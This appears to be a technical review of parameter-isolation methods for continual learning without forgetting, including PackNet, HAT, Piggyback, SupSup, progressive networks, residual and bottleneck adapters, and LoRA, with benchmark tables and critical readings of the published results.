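Batch normalisation is the best-known way a network can change even when its weights are frozen. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's activity by its mean and variance. During training, such a layer takes these statistics from the current batch and also updates running averages of them, which it uses at test time. This update needs no gradient and happens whenever training data pass through the layer, so the running averages can drift towards the new domain even if every weight is excluded from gradient descent.

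The normalisation averages can be fixed or private. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fixes them after the first domain, together with the layers' trainable scales and offsets, while Rebuffi and colleagues give each domain its own. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) compared the two choices on a 50-layer network. Private normalisation lowered the error from 28.7% to 25.9% for naming the artist of a painting, close to the 24.4% of a separate network, but only from 20.1% to 19.8% for naming hand-drawn sketches. Both choices protect the old domains equally well, so the reason to use private normalisation, which takes about 1 MB here, is that it fits unusual new inputs better.

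Forgetting can also occur in an output layer that domains share. In image classification, each domain usually has its own output units, so *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) leaves its last layer unprotected. A language model normally has one output layer for all its tokens, and Han and colleagues found much of the forgetting there, so that layer must be frozen or copied for each domain. Domains also share the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A company that adds new tokens for medical terms can train the embeddings of those tokens freely, as long as it keeps splitting text from older domains into the old tokens.

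An optimiser can change a weight even when its gradient is zero. Weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and momentum keeps moving weights in the direction of earlier gradients for a while. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, therefore block the optimiser's final update to a protected weight instead of the weight's gradient.

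These conditions all concern stored numbers, so a company can check them without old data by comparing the files from before and after training.

### A new column for each domain

The most generous private share is a whole network. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), a survey, describes this as an extreme version of parameter isolation. Its drawback is that separate networks learn nothing from one another. Rusu and colleagues' progressive networks address this by connecting each new network, or column, to the earlier ones. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

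$$h_{k,i} = \phi\Big(W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\, h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

The first term is the input from the column's own previous layer. The sum adds the activity of that same layer in every earlier column, through side connections $U$. Training on domain $k$ changes only the matrices $W_{k,i}$ and the side connections into column $k$. These connections run only from old columns to new ones. A connection in the other direction would change the old columns' outputs even if all the old weights were frozen.

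Rusu and colleagues tested the design on video games, where a network sees the screen and chooses the moves. They measured the average score throughout training on a new game as a percentage of the average for a single network trained only on that game, so 100 means that earlier games made no difference. For each method, they averaged the best three of 25 runs. Each cell gives the mean, then the median, over pairs of games.

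| Method | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 35, 7 | 41, 21 | 88, 85 |
| Full fine-tuning | 181, 160 | 133, 110 | 235, 112 |
| Two columns, the first one random | 134, 131 | 96, 95 | 185, 108 |
| Progressive, two columns | 209, 169 | 132, 112 | 491, 115 |
| Progressive, three columns | 222, 183 | 140, 111 | – |

Progressive networks keep what they learned on the earlier game, which full fine-tuning overwrites. Their median score on the new game is only slightly higher, at 112 against 110 on Atari. Their mean of 491 in the mazes comes from a few hard ones where the other methods struggled. Part of the gain there also comes from the network's larger size, since a network with a random, untrained first column already scored 185.

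Old features sometimes hurt performance. On two of the twelve new Atari games, the network did worse than one with no earlier training. Transfer was most negative where the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features. The best results came from a mixture of old and new features.

The side connections add many weights. If all columns have the same width, a new column needs one set of weights for itself and one for each column before it. Ten domains then need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sets, while ten separate networks need ten. Rusu and colleagues also found that later columns used a progressively smaller share of their capacity, and suggested pruning.

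*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes a version for robots that uses fewer parameters per connection. It replaces each side matrix of $d^2$ numbers with two thin ones that have $2rd$ numbers in all. With a width $d$ of 512 and a rank $r$ of 8, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. Each connection also has a gate between 0 and 1, which can reduce the influence of unrelated skills and shows how much the new skill uses each old one.

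### Packing several domains into one network

Trained networks usually have more weights than they need, so a new domain can use some of the spare ones. PackNet does this in three steps. Mallya and Lazebnik demonstrated it on VGG-16, an image network with about 134 million weights below its output layer. The network had already learned to recognize the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet.

1. In each layer, set the smallest half of the weights to zero and retrain the rest for a short time, to recover the lost accuracy. Freeze these 67 million weights.
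2. Train the 67 million free weights on a new domain, such as bird species. The network also uses the frozen weights but can't change them.
3. Set the smallest three quarters of the newly trained weights to zero, retrain the remaining 16.75 million, and freeze them. This leaves about 50 million free weights for the next domain.

When the network is given a picture from an old domain, the program switches off every weight added for later domains, so the network computes exactly what it did before it was trained on them. For a newer domain, the network uses that domain's weights and those of all earlier domains. The program therefore only has to record which domain first used each weight. With four domains, this takes two bits per weight, or 34 MB on top of the original 537 MB.

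After PackNet had learned three added domains, its error on ImageNet was 29.3%, compared with 39.2% for learning without forgetting. The error had risen from 28.4% because of the pruning, before any new domain was added, and it rose no further because PackNet keeps the pruned network unchanged. Pruning three quarters of the weights at the start raised the ImageNet error to 30.9% but left more weights for the new domains, and the error on car models fell from 18.1% to 15.8%.

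Each added domain leaves fewer free weights for the next. Mallya and Lazebnik's error on car models was 16.0% when they added that domain first, 18.3% when they added it second and 19.9% when they added it third. They suggest adding the hardest or least related domain first, which helps only if the domains are known in advance. Aljundi notes more generally that no model of fixed capacity can preserve everything over an unlimited sequence of tasks.

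### Masks over units

PackNet's user has to decide beforehand what share of the weights each domain keeps. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) set this share during training. Their method, HAT, learns a mask for each domain that multiplies every hidden unit's output by a number close to 0 or 1. A penalty discourages the use of new units but not the reuse of units from earlier domains.

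While the network learns a later domain, HAT freezes a weight only if earlier domains used the units at both of its ends. This is enough to protect the earlier domains. If an earlier domain did not use the unit where the connection starts, that domain's mask sets the unit's output to zero, so the weight has no effect on the domain. If the domain did not use the unit where the connection ends, its mask discards that unit's output.

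HAT's masks are not quite binary, so the weights an old domain uses can still change slightly. A setting for the masks' sharpness controls how much. But HAT stores only one number per unit for each domain, while other methods store one or more bits for every weight.

Serrà and colleagues trained networks of 7.1 million weights on eight image datasets in ten random orders. They report a "forgetting ratio", where 0 means performance as good as joint training and −1 means performance no better than chance. PathNet, in the table, is an older method that freezes selected paths through a network of modules.

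| Method | After 2 datasets | After 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | −0.14 | −0.80 |
| Ordinary sequential training | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| Training only the last layer | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| EWC | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| PathNet | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The measure's name is misleading because a poor score can also reflect a failure to learn. Progressive networks and PathNet never forget, as Serrà and colleagues say, so their shortfall is entirely a failure to learn. Every method had the same total number of weights, but these two had to divide theirs among the datasets in advance, so each dataset got a small network. HAT's lead over them shows that it used limited space better, but isn't evidence that it forgot less.

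A single dataset can need very little space. When Serrà and colleagues set HAT to learn compact networks, it needed between 1% and 21% of the weights, depending on the dataset. Yet even HAT fills up in the end. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, trace the problem to permanent freezing and replace it with smaller updates. If $m$ earlier domains use a weight, they multiply its update by

$$\frac{r}{m+r}$$

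where $r$ grows as free capacity runs out. With $r = 0.1$, a weight that one earlier domain uses moves at 9% of the normal rate, and one that nine domains use moves at 1%. On long sequences this gave better average accuracy than HAT, along with some forgetting. Once old weights can move at all, the invariance proof no longer applies, and the result again depends on the data.

### Masks over weights that never change

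Piggyback doesn't run out of free weights, because it doesn't train the shared network's weights. All domains use the same frozen network, and each has a private mask that switches off some of the network's weights. To learn a mask, the program gives every weight a starting score of 0.01 and switches off any weight whose score falls below 0.005. Training adjusts only the scores and a new output layer. Afterwards the program discards the scores and keeps one bit per weight. Since a weight normally takes 32 bits, each mask adds about 3% to the size of the network.

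Mallya and colleagues compared Piggyback with PackNet on VGG-16, adding five domains to ImageNet. The table gives error rates. The first PackNet column is for adding the domains from top to bottom, and the second for the reverse order.

| Domain | Output layer only | PackNet | PackNet, reversed | Piggyback | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
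| Birds | 36.5% | 22.3% | 29.7% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Cars | 54.7% | 15.8% | 21.7% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Flowers | 20.0% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Paintings | 49.5% | 32.8% | 31.5% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
| Sketches | 58.5% | 28.6% | 24.9% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Total size | 537 MB | 587 MB | 587 MB | 621 MB | 3,222 MB |

Piggyback matched separate networks at a fifth of their size, and the order of the domains made no difference. But in deeper networks without private normalisation, it was typically about two points worse than separate networks. The masks also give a rough idea of how far each domain is from ImageNet. The flowers mask switched off 4.5% of the weights, and the paintings mask switched off 34%.

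The frozen network has to be good. With a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the error on birds was 18.4%. The error rose to 28.5% when the frozen network had learned only to recognise scenes, and to 66.2% when its weights were random. Domains added later also can't help each other, because each mask selects only from what the original network learned.

An error of 66% among 200 species of bird is still far better than chance, though the frozen weights had never been trained. Wortsman and colleagues built their method, SupSup, on untrained weights. They set each weight at random to plus or minus a constant, leave it fixed, and learn one mask, or supermask, per domain. The program can regenerate the weights from the random seed, so it doesn't have to store them.

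"Supermasks in Superposition" divided ImageNet into 100 problems of ten classes each. Its method, SupSup, averaged 89.6% accuracy with 195 MB of masks and 86.4% with 65.5 MB. A hundred separately trained networks averaged 92.6% but needed over 10,000 MB. Each problem had about 13,000 pictures for its ten classes, which made it easier than the bird dataset, with only 6,000 pictures for 200 species. SupSup also learned 2,500 versions of the handwritten digits, each with the pixels in a different order.

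SupSup is the clearest support for the view that private parameters alone prevent forgetting, because its shared weights contain no knowledge of any domain. It also partly solves Piggyback's problem with later domains, since a new mask can start from the average of the earlier ones. Wortsman and colleagues found that this helped.

### Memory, retention and reuse

To compare the designs' memory use, suppose one network takes 100 MB and has to serve ten domains. The sizes below follow from the storage rules and leave out the output layers.

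| Design | Size for ten domains | Old domains | What a new domain can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 1,000 MB | Exact | Nothing, except as a starting point |
| Progressive networks | About 5,500 MB with full side connections | Exact | Features of every earlier domain |
| PackNet | 113 MB | Exact after the first pruning | Weights of every earlier domain |
| HAT | Slightly over 100 MB | Nearly exact | Units of every earlier domain |
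| Piggyback | 128 MB | Exact | The original network only |
| SupSup | 31 MB | Exact | Earlier masks as a starting point |

PackNet and HAT save memory by dividing a fixed set of weights among domains, so their sizes don't indicate how well they would perform on the tenth domain. Piggyback and SupSup don't limit the number of domains in this way, but each new domain can use only weights chosen before it arrived. Progressive networks offer the most reuse and the most room for new features, but they soon need more parameters than separate networks would. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that their small adapters also preserve performance on the original domain exactly, and add far fewer parameters than new columns do.

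### When the important weights change during training

Some methods for language models freeze only the weights that seem most important and let the others change. Lin and colleagues tested whether an early choice of such weights stays valid. While training Llama 3 8B on a series of tasks, they kept a running average of each weight's squared gradient and marked the top 1% of weights as important. They then measured the overlap between the first selection and later ones as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 78.3% a quarter of the way through training and 44.7% at the end.

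A large share of the originally protected weights, about 38%, had been replaced. Lin and colleagues conclude that more than half had been, but two sets of equal size with an overlap of 44.7% by this measure have about 62% of their members in common. The selection changed much more in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with the earlier finding that forgetting is concentrated near the output.

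Their remedy, evolving parameter isolation, chooses the protected 1% again every 500 steps. They trained the model on mathematics, code, logic, instructions and dialogue in turn and measured what share of its earlier performance it lost. The model lost 7.9% on average with ordinary training in stages, 5.1% with a fixed selection and 4.7% with the evolving one. Its final mathematics scores were 56.9%, 59.2% and 61.8%, respectively. It lost the most, 9.4%, when trained on a mixture of all the tasks, although joint training normally causes the least forgetting. This unexpected result is a reason for some caution about the small difference between the fixed and evolving selections.

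Neither selection could have stopped the forgetting completely, because 99% of the weights remained shared and trainable. Protecting more weights did not help either, as a fixed selection of 5% lowered the average score over all tasks from 7.68 to 7.12 out of 10. Changes in the unprotected weights also help explain why importance shifts, because the effect of one weight on the output depends on the values of the rest. Protecting a few weights while the others change can therefore leave the wrong ones protected.

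PackNet and Piggyback keep every weight that an old domain uses fixed, so the weight's importance to that domain can't change. PackNet also chooses which weights to keep after training on the domain, when it is known which ones the domain needs. Changes in importance are a serious problem for partial freezing and for any method that divides up the weights early in training, but they don't affect the proof.

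## Small adapters for each domain

Piggyback stores one private bit for every shared weight. An adapter can be much smaller because it uses the shared weights unchanged in every domain and adds only a few new parameters. This can be enough because a network trained on broad data already computes most of the features a new domain needs. The private parameters only have to change how strongly the network uses each feature and how it combines them.

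### Private scales and biases

A convolutional layer computes features at every position in a picture, such as the strength of a vertical edge or the amount of red, and stores each feature in its own channel. A normalisation layer then multiplies each channel by a scale and adds a bias. Giving every domain its own scales and biases is one of the most parameter-efficient ways to adapt a network. A layer with 256 channels needs 512 private parameters per domain. This is less than 0.1% of the number of weights in the layer's filters, which each cover a 3×3 patch of all 256 channels and together have 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights.

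Rebuffi and colleagues tested this on their ten image collections. They trained a 28-layer network on ImageNet, with every picture shrunk to 72 pixels on its shorter side, and then froze the filters. With only a new output layer for each domain, the network got 43.5% of house numbers and 68.2% of traffic signs right. Adding private scales and biases raised these figures to 94.1% and 95.8%, within three points of a network fine-tuned on that domain alone. Accuracy on aircraft models rose from 23.3% to 43.1%, far below the 60.3% reached by full fine-tuning, and accuracy on flowers hardly changed.

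A scale can strengthen a feature, weaken it or switch it off, but it cannot combine two features into a new one. Telling apart a hundred similar models of aircraft probably requires new combinations.

### How a residual adapter works

Residual adapters can also mix channels. Let $x$ be the list of $C$ feature values at one position in the picture. The adapter computes

$$g(x;\alpha) = x + \alpha x$$

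where $\alpha$ is a table of $C \times C$ private coefficients. The network applies the same table at every position without looking at neighbouring positions, so this is a bank of 1×1 filters.

Suppose there are only two channels, with an edge strength of 0.8 and a redness of 0.5, and the new domain is house numbers, where colour is irrelevant. One possible adapter gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.4\\0 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

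The digit adapter's table removes the redness channel and makes the edges of red digits stand out more. The shared filters in the next layer then work on the new values. For a road sign, the network uses a different table and keeps the redness channel.

If all the coefficients are zero, $\alpha x$ is zero and the output is $x$, as if the adapter were not there. Weight decay shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so it pulls an adapted network back towards the original. This helps when a domain has few examples, because a network that stays close to a good starting point is less likely to memorise them.

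Rebuffi and colleagues put the adapters in a residual network, which consists of blocks that add their input back to their output. Each block has two convolutional layers, and each of those gets an adapter. With filters of $h \times h$ positions and $C$ channels, a block has

$$2(h^2C^2 + hC) \text{ shared parameters and } 2(C^2 + 5C) \text{ private ones}$$

The $5C$ term covers the biases and the normalisation layers, which are also private. For $h = 3$ and $C = 256$, the block has 1,181,184 shared parameters and 133,632 private ones, so each domain adds about 11%. Ten domains need about twice as many parameters as one ordinary network.

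### Ten image domains

The table compares different amounts of private adaptation on some of the ten domains. The last column shows results for ten separate networks, each pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one domain.

| Domain | New output layer only | Private scales and biases | Adapters | Adapters, tuned weight decay | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.9% |
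| Aircraft | 23.3% | 43.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 60.3% |
| Traffic signs | 68.2% | 95.8% | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| House numbers | 43.5% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Handwritten characters | 58.8% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Flowers | 73.7% | 74.1% | 66.2% | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| Mean of all ten | 54.3% | 71.8% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| Total size | 1× | 1.01× | 2× | 2× | 10× |

With the same weight decay for every domain, the adapters did worse on flowers than an unchanged network with a new output layer. The flower collection has only about 2,000 pictures, and the adapters overfitted. Stronger weight decay on the small collections raised the result on flowers by 15 points and the overall mean by three, which put the adapters ahead of the separate networks.

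Rebuffi and colleagues also scored each method with a formula that, like a decathlon, rewards good performance in every event:

$$S = \sum_{d=1}^{10} 1000 \left(\frac{\max(0,\; E_d^{\max} - E_d)}{E_d^{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $E_d$ is the error rate on domain $d$ and $E_d^{\max}$ is twice the error of the fine-tuned network. A fine-tuned network therefore gets 250 points per domain, or 2,500 in all. Adapters with uniform weight decay scored 2,118, including only 8 points for flowers, and tuning the weight decay raised the total to 2,621. Private scales and biases scored 1,363, so they did poorly on some domains despite their respectable mean.

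The extra parameters alone do not explain the adapters' success. Ten networks trained from scratch averaged 70.3%, and adding adapters to them raised this only to 71.1%. Fine-tuning the last two convolutional layers for each domain also doubled the model's size, but this large change at the end of the network averaged 64.7%, compared with 73.9% for small adapters throughout it. Removing the "$x\,+$" from the adapter lowered its mean to 70.3% and slowed training.

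### What happened to ImageNet

Fine-tuning all the weights on a single new domain reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 59.9% to between 0.2% and 27.2%. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories would give 0.1%. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after training on one new domain, for fine-tuning and for learning without forgetting at two learning rates.

| New domain | Fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting, high rate | Learning without forgetting, low rate |
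|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.3% |
| Pedestrians | 0.6% | 23.8% | 53.3% |
| Aircraft | 1.1% | 4.1% | 38.0% |
| Traffic signs | 1.4% | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 13.4% | 3.0% | 21.0% |
| Flowers | 27.2% | 34.2% | 45.7% |

With adapters, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 59.7% whatever the new domain was, as the invariance proof implies. Learning without forgetting preserved ImageNet accuracy better at the low learning rate than at the high one, but its accuracy on aircraft was 50.6% instead of 61.1%. At the high rate, it trained ten separate networks well, with a mean accuracy of 76.9%, but it could not replace them with one network.

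The published forgetting table also lists accuracy on the new domains, but five of its nine fine-tuning scores disagree with the main table. For flowers, it lists 73.6%, while the main table lists 81.4%. All five scores match those of the frozen network with a new output layer, so this looks like a copying error. It does not affect the ImageNet figures.

Rebuffi and colleagues then unfroze the shared weights and trained everything jointly, taking a batch from each domain in turn. Afterwards they trained the adapters again to fit the changed shared weights. Mean accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.2%, with gains of almost two points on aircraft and flowers, while accuracy on ImageNet fell to 59.2%. Freezing had therefore reduced mean accuracy only slightly in this case. The joint step needs the data of all ten domains at once. A wider shared network with adapters raised the mean further, to 79.4%.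 It took about 12 times the original space, only slightly more than ten separate networks.

### Series, parallel, and which layers to adapt

A residual adapter of the 2017 kind works in series, on the output of a shared filter. Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2018), in *Efficient parametrization of multi-domain deep neural networks*, compared this with an adapter that works in parallel, on the filter's input. If $f * x$ is the output of the shared filters, the two versions are

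$$y_{\text{series}} = f * x + \alpha\,(f * x), \qquad y_{\text{parallel}} = f * x + \alpha x$$

Both have the same number of private parameters. The researchers used a 26-layer network and also tried adapters in only the early, middle or late third of it.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Decathlon score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned networks | 76.9% | 3,096 |
| Series adapters | 77.2% | 3,159 |
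| Parallel adapters | 78.1% | 3,412 |
| Parallel, early layers only | 75.3% | 2,610 |
| Parallel, middle layers only | 76.4% | 2,852 |
| Parallel, late layers only | 77.4% | 3,159 |
| Parallel, compressed | 78.4% | 3,398 |

The fine-tuned networks score above their earlier 2,500 because this training used better data augmentation, so scores are comparable only within this table.

Parallel adapters also have the practical advantage that they can be added to any trained network, including one that somebody else trained. Series adapters worked best if they were already in the network when it trained on ImageNet, and adding them later lowered the average score over four datasets by 1.73 points.

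Adapting the late layers helped most, which agrees with the finding that new training mainly disrupts the layers near the output. But an adapter for a layer with $C$ channels has about $C^2$ parameters, and the late layers have 256 channels while the early ones have 64. The late adapters are therefore roughly 16 times larger than the early ones, which may explain part of the larger benefit. Adapters in all three parts of the network did better than adapters in any one part.

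For the compressed version, Rebuffi and colleagues stacked the finished adapters of all domains and approximated each one as a product, $\alpha_d \approx \beta\gamma_d^{\top}$, where $\beta$ is shared by all domains and $\gamma_d$ is private to each. They then froze $\beta$ and retrained each $\gamma_d$. This halved the adapters' size and raised accuracy on aircraft from 64.2% to 66.0%, perhaps because small domains could use combinations of features learned from larger ones. But compression changes the adapters of old domains, so the network's outputs on those domains also change. Zero forgetting is guaranteed again only once $\beta$ is fixed.

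Adapters beat full fine-tuning on two small and medium-sized datasets, whether the network trained on part or all of the data. On more than two million photographs of places, however, full fine-tuning reached 51.1% and adapters only 47.2%. With that much data there is more to learn and less risk of overfitting, so the small number of private parameters becomes a limitation. Accuracy on a new domain also fell steadily when the shared network had been pretrained on fewer ImageNet categories.

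### Bottleneck adapters for language

A table of $C \times C$ coefficients is large if the network is wide. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, made adapters whose size the user can choose. The adapter first reduces the $d$ values for each token to a smaller number $m$, applies a fixed curve $\phi$, and expands the result to $d$ values again:

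$$g(x) = x + W_{\text{up}}\,\phi(W_{\text{down}}\,x + b_1) + b_2$$

Each of the two matrices has $md$ weights, so with the biases the adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in every layer of BERT, an early pretrained language model. BERT is a transformer, like most language models, and each of its layers has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. One adapter follows each part.

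The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. With $m = 64$, each adapter has 132,160 parameters, and the 48 adapters together have 6.3 million, or about 2% of the model's 330 million. Training starts with the adapters' weights near zero, so the model begins almost unchanged. Starting from larger random values made performance worse.

On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, adapters averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning averaged 80.4. Covering all nine tests required a total of 1.3 times BERT's size using adapters, compared with nine times using separate models. The adapter results use the best adapter size for each test. With the adapter size fixed at 64, the average was 79.6.

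The result was similar on 17 further classification tasks, where adapters averaged 73.3% and fine-tuning 73.7%. But a search over simpler models without BERT reached 72.7% on the same tasks, so they are not very sensitive to how one adapts BERT. A test of whether one sentence follows from another separates the methods better:

| What Houlsby and colleagues trained | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
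| Everything | all | 84.4% |
| Adapters with $m = 64$ | about 2 million | 83.7% |
| The top layer | about 9 million | 77.8% |

Private normalisation alone, with 40,000 parameters, was about four points worse than full fine-tuning here. As with images, this was too weak on its own, and spreading small changes over the whole network worked better than retraining its top layers.

Houlsby and colleagues also removed trained adapters to see which ones mattered. Removing the adapters from any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 2%, but removing all of them left the model no better than one that always gives the most common answer. On the sentence test, removing the adapters from the five lowest layers made almost no difference, so most of the useful adaptation was again near the output.

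### Translation in six domains

Translation companies face this problem in practice because one customer's contracts and another's software manuals need different vocabulary and style. In *A Study of Residual Adapters for Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation*, Pham, Crego and colleagues (2020) trained an English-to-French system on a mix of six kinds of text. They then froze it and trained a set of bottleneck adapters for each kind. The table gives BLEU scores.

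| System | Medical | Law | Banking | Talks | Software | Koran | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training only | 37.3 | 54.6 | 50.1 | 33.5 | 43.2 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| With adapters | 37.3 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 90.2 | 53.3 |
| Six fine-tuned models | 37.7 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 34.0 | 46.8 | 90.8 | 53.8 |

Adapters brought most of the benefit of six separate models. Medical text, which made up about two thirds of the training data, gained nothing, probably because the mixed system was already well suited to it. The Koran, the smallest domain, gained the most. In a larger English-to-German experiment, adapters raised the banking score from 38.1 to 49.0 but changed the scores for the four large domains by less than a point.

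These adapters were not especially small, with 12 million private parameters per domain and 65 million shared ones. Six domains therefore took about 137 million parameters, instead of 390 million for six separate networks. Using adapters in only three of the six layers lowered the mean to 52.7, and using them in only one lowered it to about 52.

Pham and colleagues also trained the shared weights and the adapters together from the start. This gave a mean score of 51.9, worse than training the shared weights first. The shared weights had come to depend on the adapters, so when the adapters were switched off, the mean fell to 36.4, compared with 49.4 for ordinary mixed training, and the score on the Koran fell to 15.2. A separately trained base is useful without adapters and gives each adapter a fixed starting point.

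The adapters help only when given the right domain label. When Pham and colleagues assigned labels at random, the mean score fell from 53.3 to 38.4, well below that of the system without adapters. A variant that weakens the adapter on words that do not seem typical of its domain scored 49.0 with random labels.

### Low-rank adaptation

Bottleneck adapters slow a model down, because they are extra layers and each has to wait for the one before. In GPT-2 with a single short input, they added 21% to 30% to the response time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided this by putting the private parameters beside an existing weight matrix. If $W_0$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the layer computes

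$$h = W_0 x + \gamma\,BAx$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, usually a constant divided by $r$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is the number of separate patterns the correction can respond to.

The adapter for house numbers above has rank one because it is the product of the column $(0.4, -1)$ and the row $(0, 1)$. The row measures the redness, and the column adds 0.4 times that amount to the edges and subtracts all of it from the redness. Storing the column and row separately saves no weights with only two channels, but it saves many in a large model. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the number in the full matrix.

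LoRA is closely related to the compressed parallel adapter, but it trains both thin matrices from the start. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.

After training, a program can add $\gamma BA$ to $W_0$ and store a single matrix, so the model runs as fast as the original. To switch domains, the program subtracts the old domain's correction and adds the new one's. It should keep a copy of $W_0$, since rounding errors from repeated switches could slowly alter the shared weights.

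Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. In the table, one task is to turn questions into database queries, and the other is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Trained parameters | Database queries | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8% | 89.5% |
| Biases only | 14.2 million | 71.3% | 91.0% |
| Bottleneck adapters | 40.1 million | 73.2% | 91.5% |
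| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4% | 91.7% |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0% | 91.6% |

The scores for database queries vary by about half a point between runs, so LoRA and full fine-tuning perform about equally on that task. The smaller LoRA trained about 0.003% of the parameters. Raising the rank from 1 to 64 made no clear difference. Hu and colleagues did not expect such small ranks to work for every task. They might not, for example, be enough to adapt a model to a language other than the one it was pretrained on.

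LoRA prevents forgetting only if each domain has its own $A$ and $B$. Bach and colleagues instead trained a single LoRA on all their datasets.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Later comparisons differ on how well the GPT-3 result generalizes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects several. With a smaller language model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks. With Llama 2 7B, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning, but not for continued pretraining on large amounts of text. Another analysis found that earlier reports of equal performance had often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it.

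Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains much of this disagreement by capacity and training settings. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each. On ordinary datasets for instruction following and reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. An adapter with too few parameters for its data learns more slowly, which may also be why adapters fell short on the two million photographs of places.

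Reinforcement learning needed so little capacity that even a rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Thinking Machines Lab suggests this is because a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-one LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters.

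The learning rate and the choice of matrices to adapt made a large difference. LoRA worked best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, a guide for users of its training service, warns that people often keep the old rate by mistake. LoRA also had to cover the feedforward matrices. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, as many others did afterwards. In the 2025 experiments, adapting attention alone did worse than adapting the feedforward part alone, even with the same number of parameters. In some cases, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

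Small adapters can be enough for images too. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), training 0.26% of a network's weights gave a score of 0.679, against 0.698 for training all of them. The difference was well within the variation between runs, and raising the adapter rank above four brought no improvement. A comparison in a smaller network had an uncertainty of ±0.151, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

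### Procedures that LoRA failed to learn

The strongest recent evidence against LoRA comes from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained Qwen models on invented customer-service conversations that follow a flowchart, such as one for collecting a traveller's wishes, offering destinations and confirming a booking. The models never saw the flowchart and had to learn the procedure from the conversations. Another language model played the customer, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well the trained model carried out the procedure.

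| Procedure | Points in the flowchart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The LoRA models for travel booking nearly always reached the end of the conversation, but they skipped decisions or left out required information. With a second judge model, the differences were smaller but the ranking was the same.

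Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, since the rank-128 adapter for travel booking had 104 million parameters for 1,912 conversations and did worse than the smaller ones. Dennis and colleagues point to the rank of the weight change. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and found that a rank-128 matrix could reproduce at most 43% to 51% of the difference, measured by squared size.

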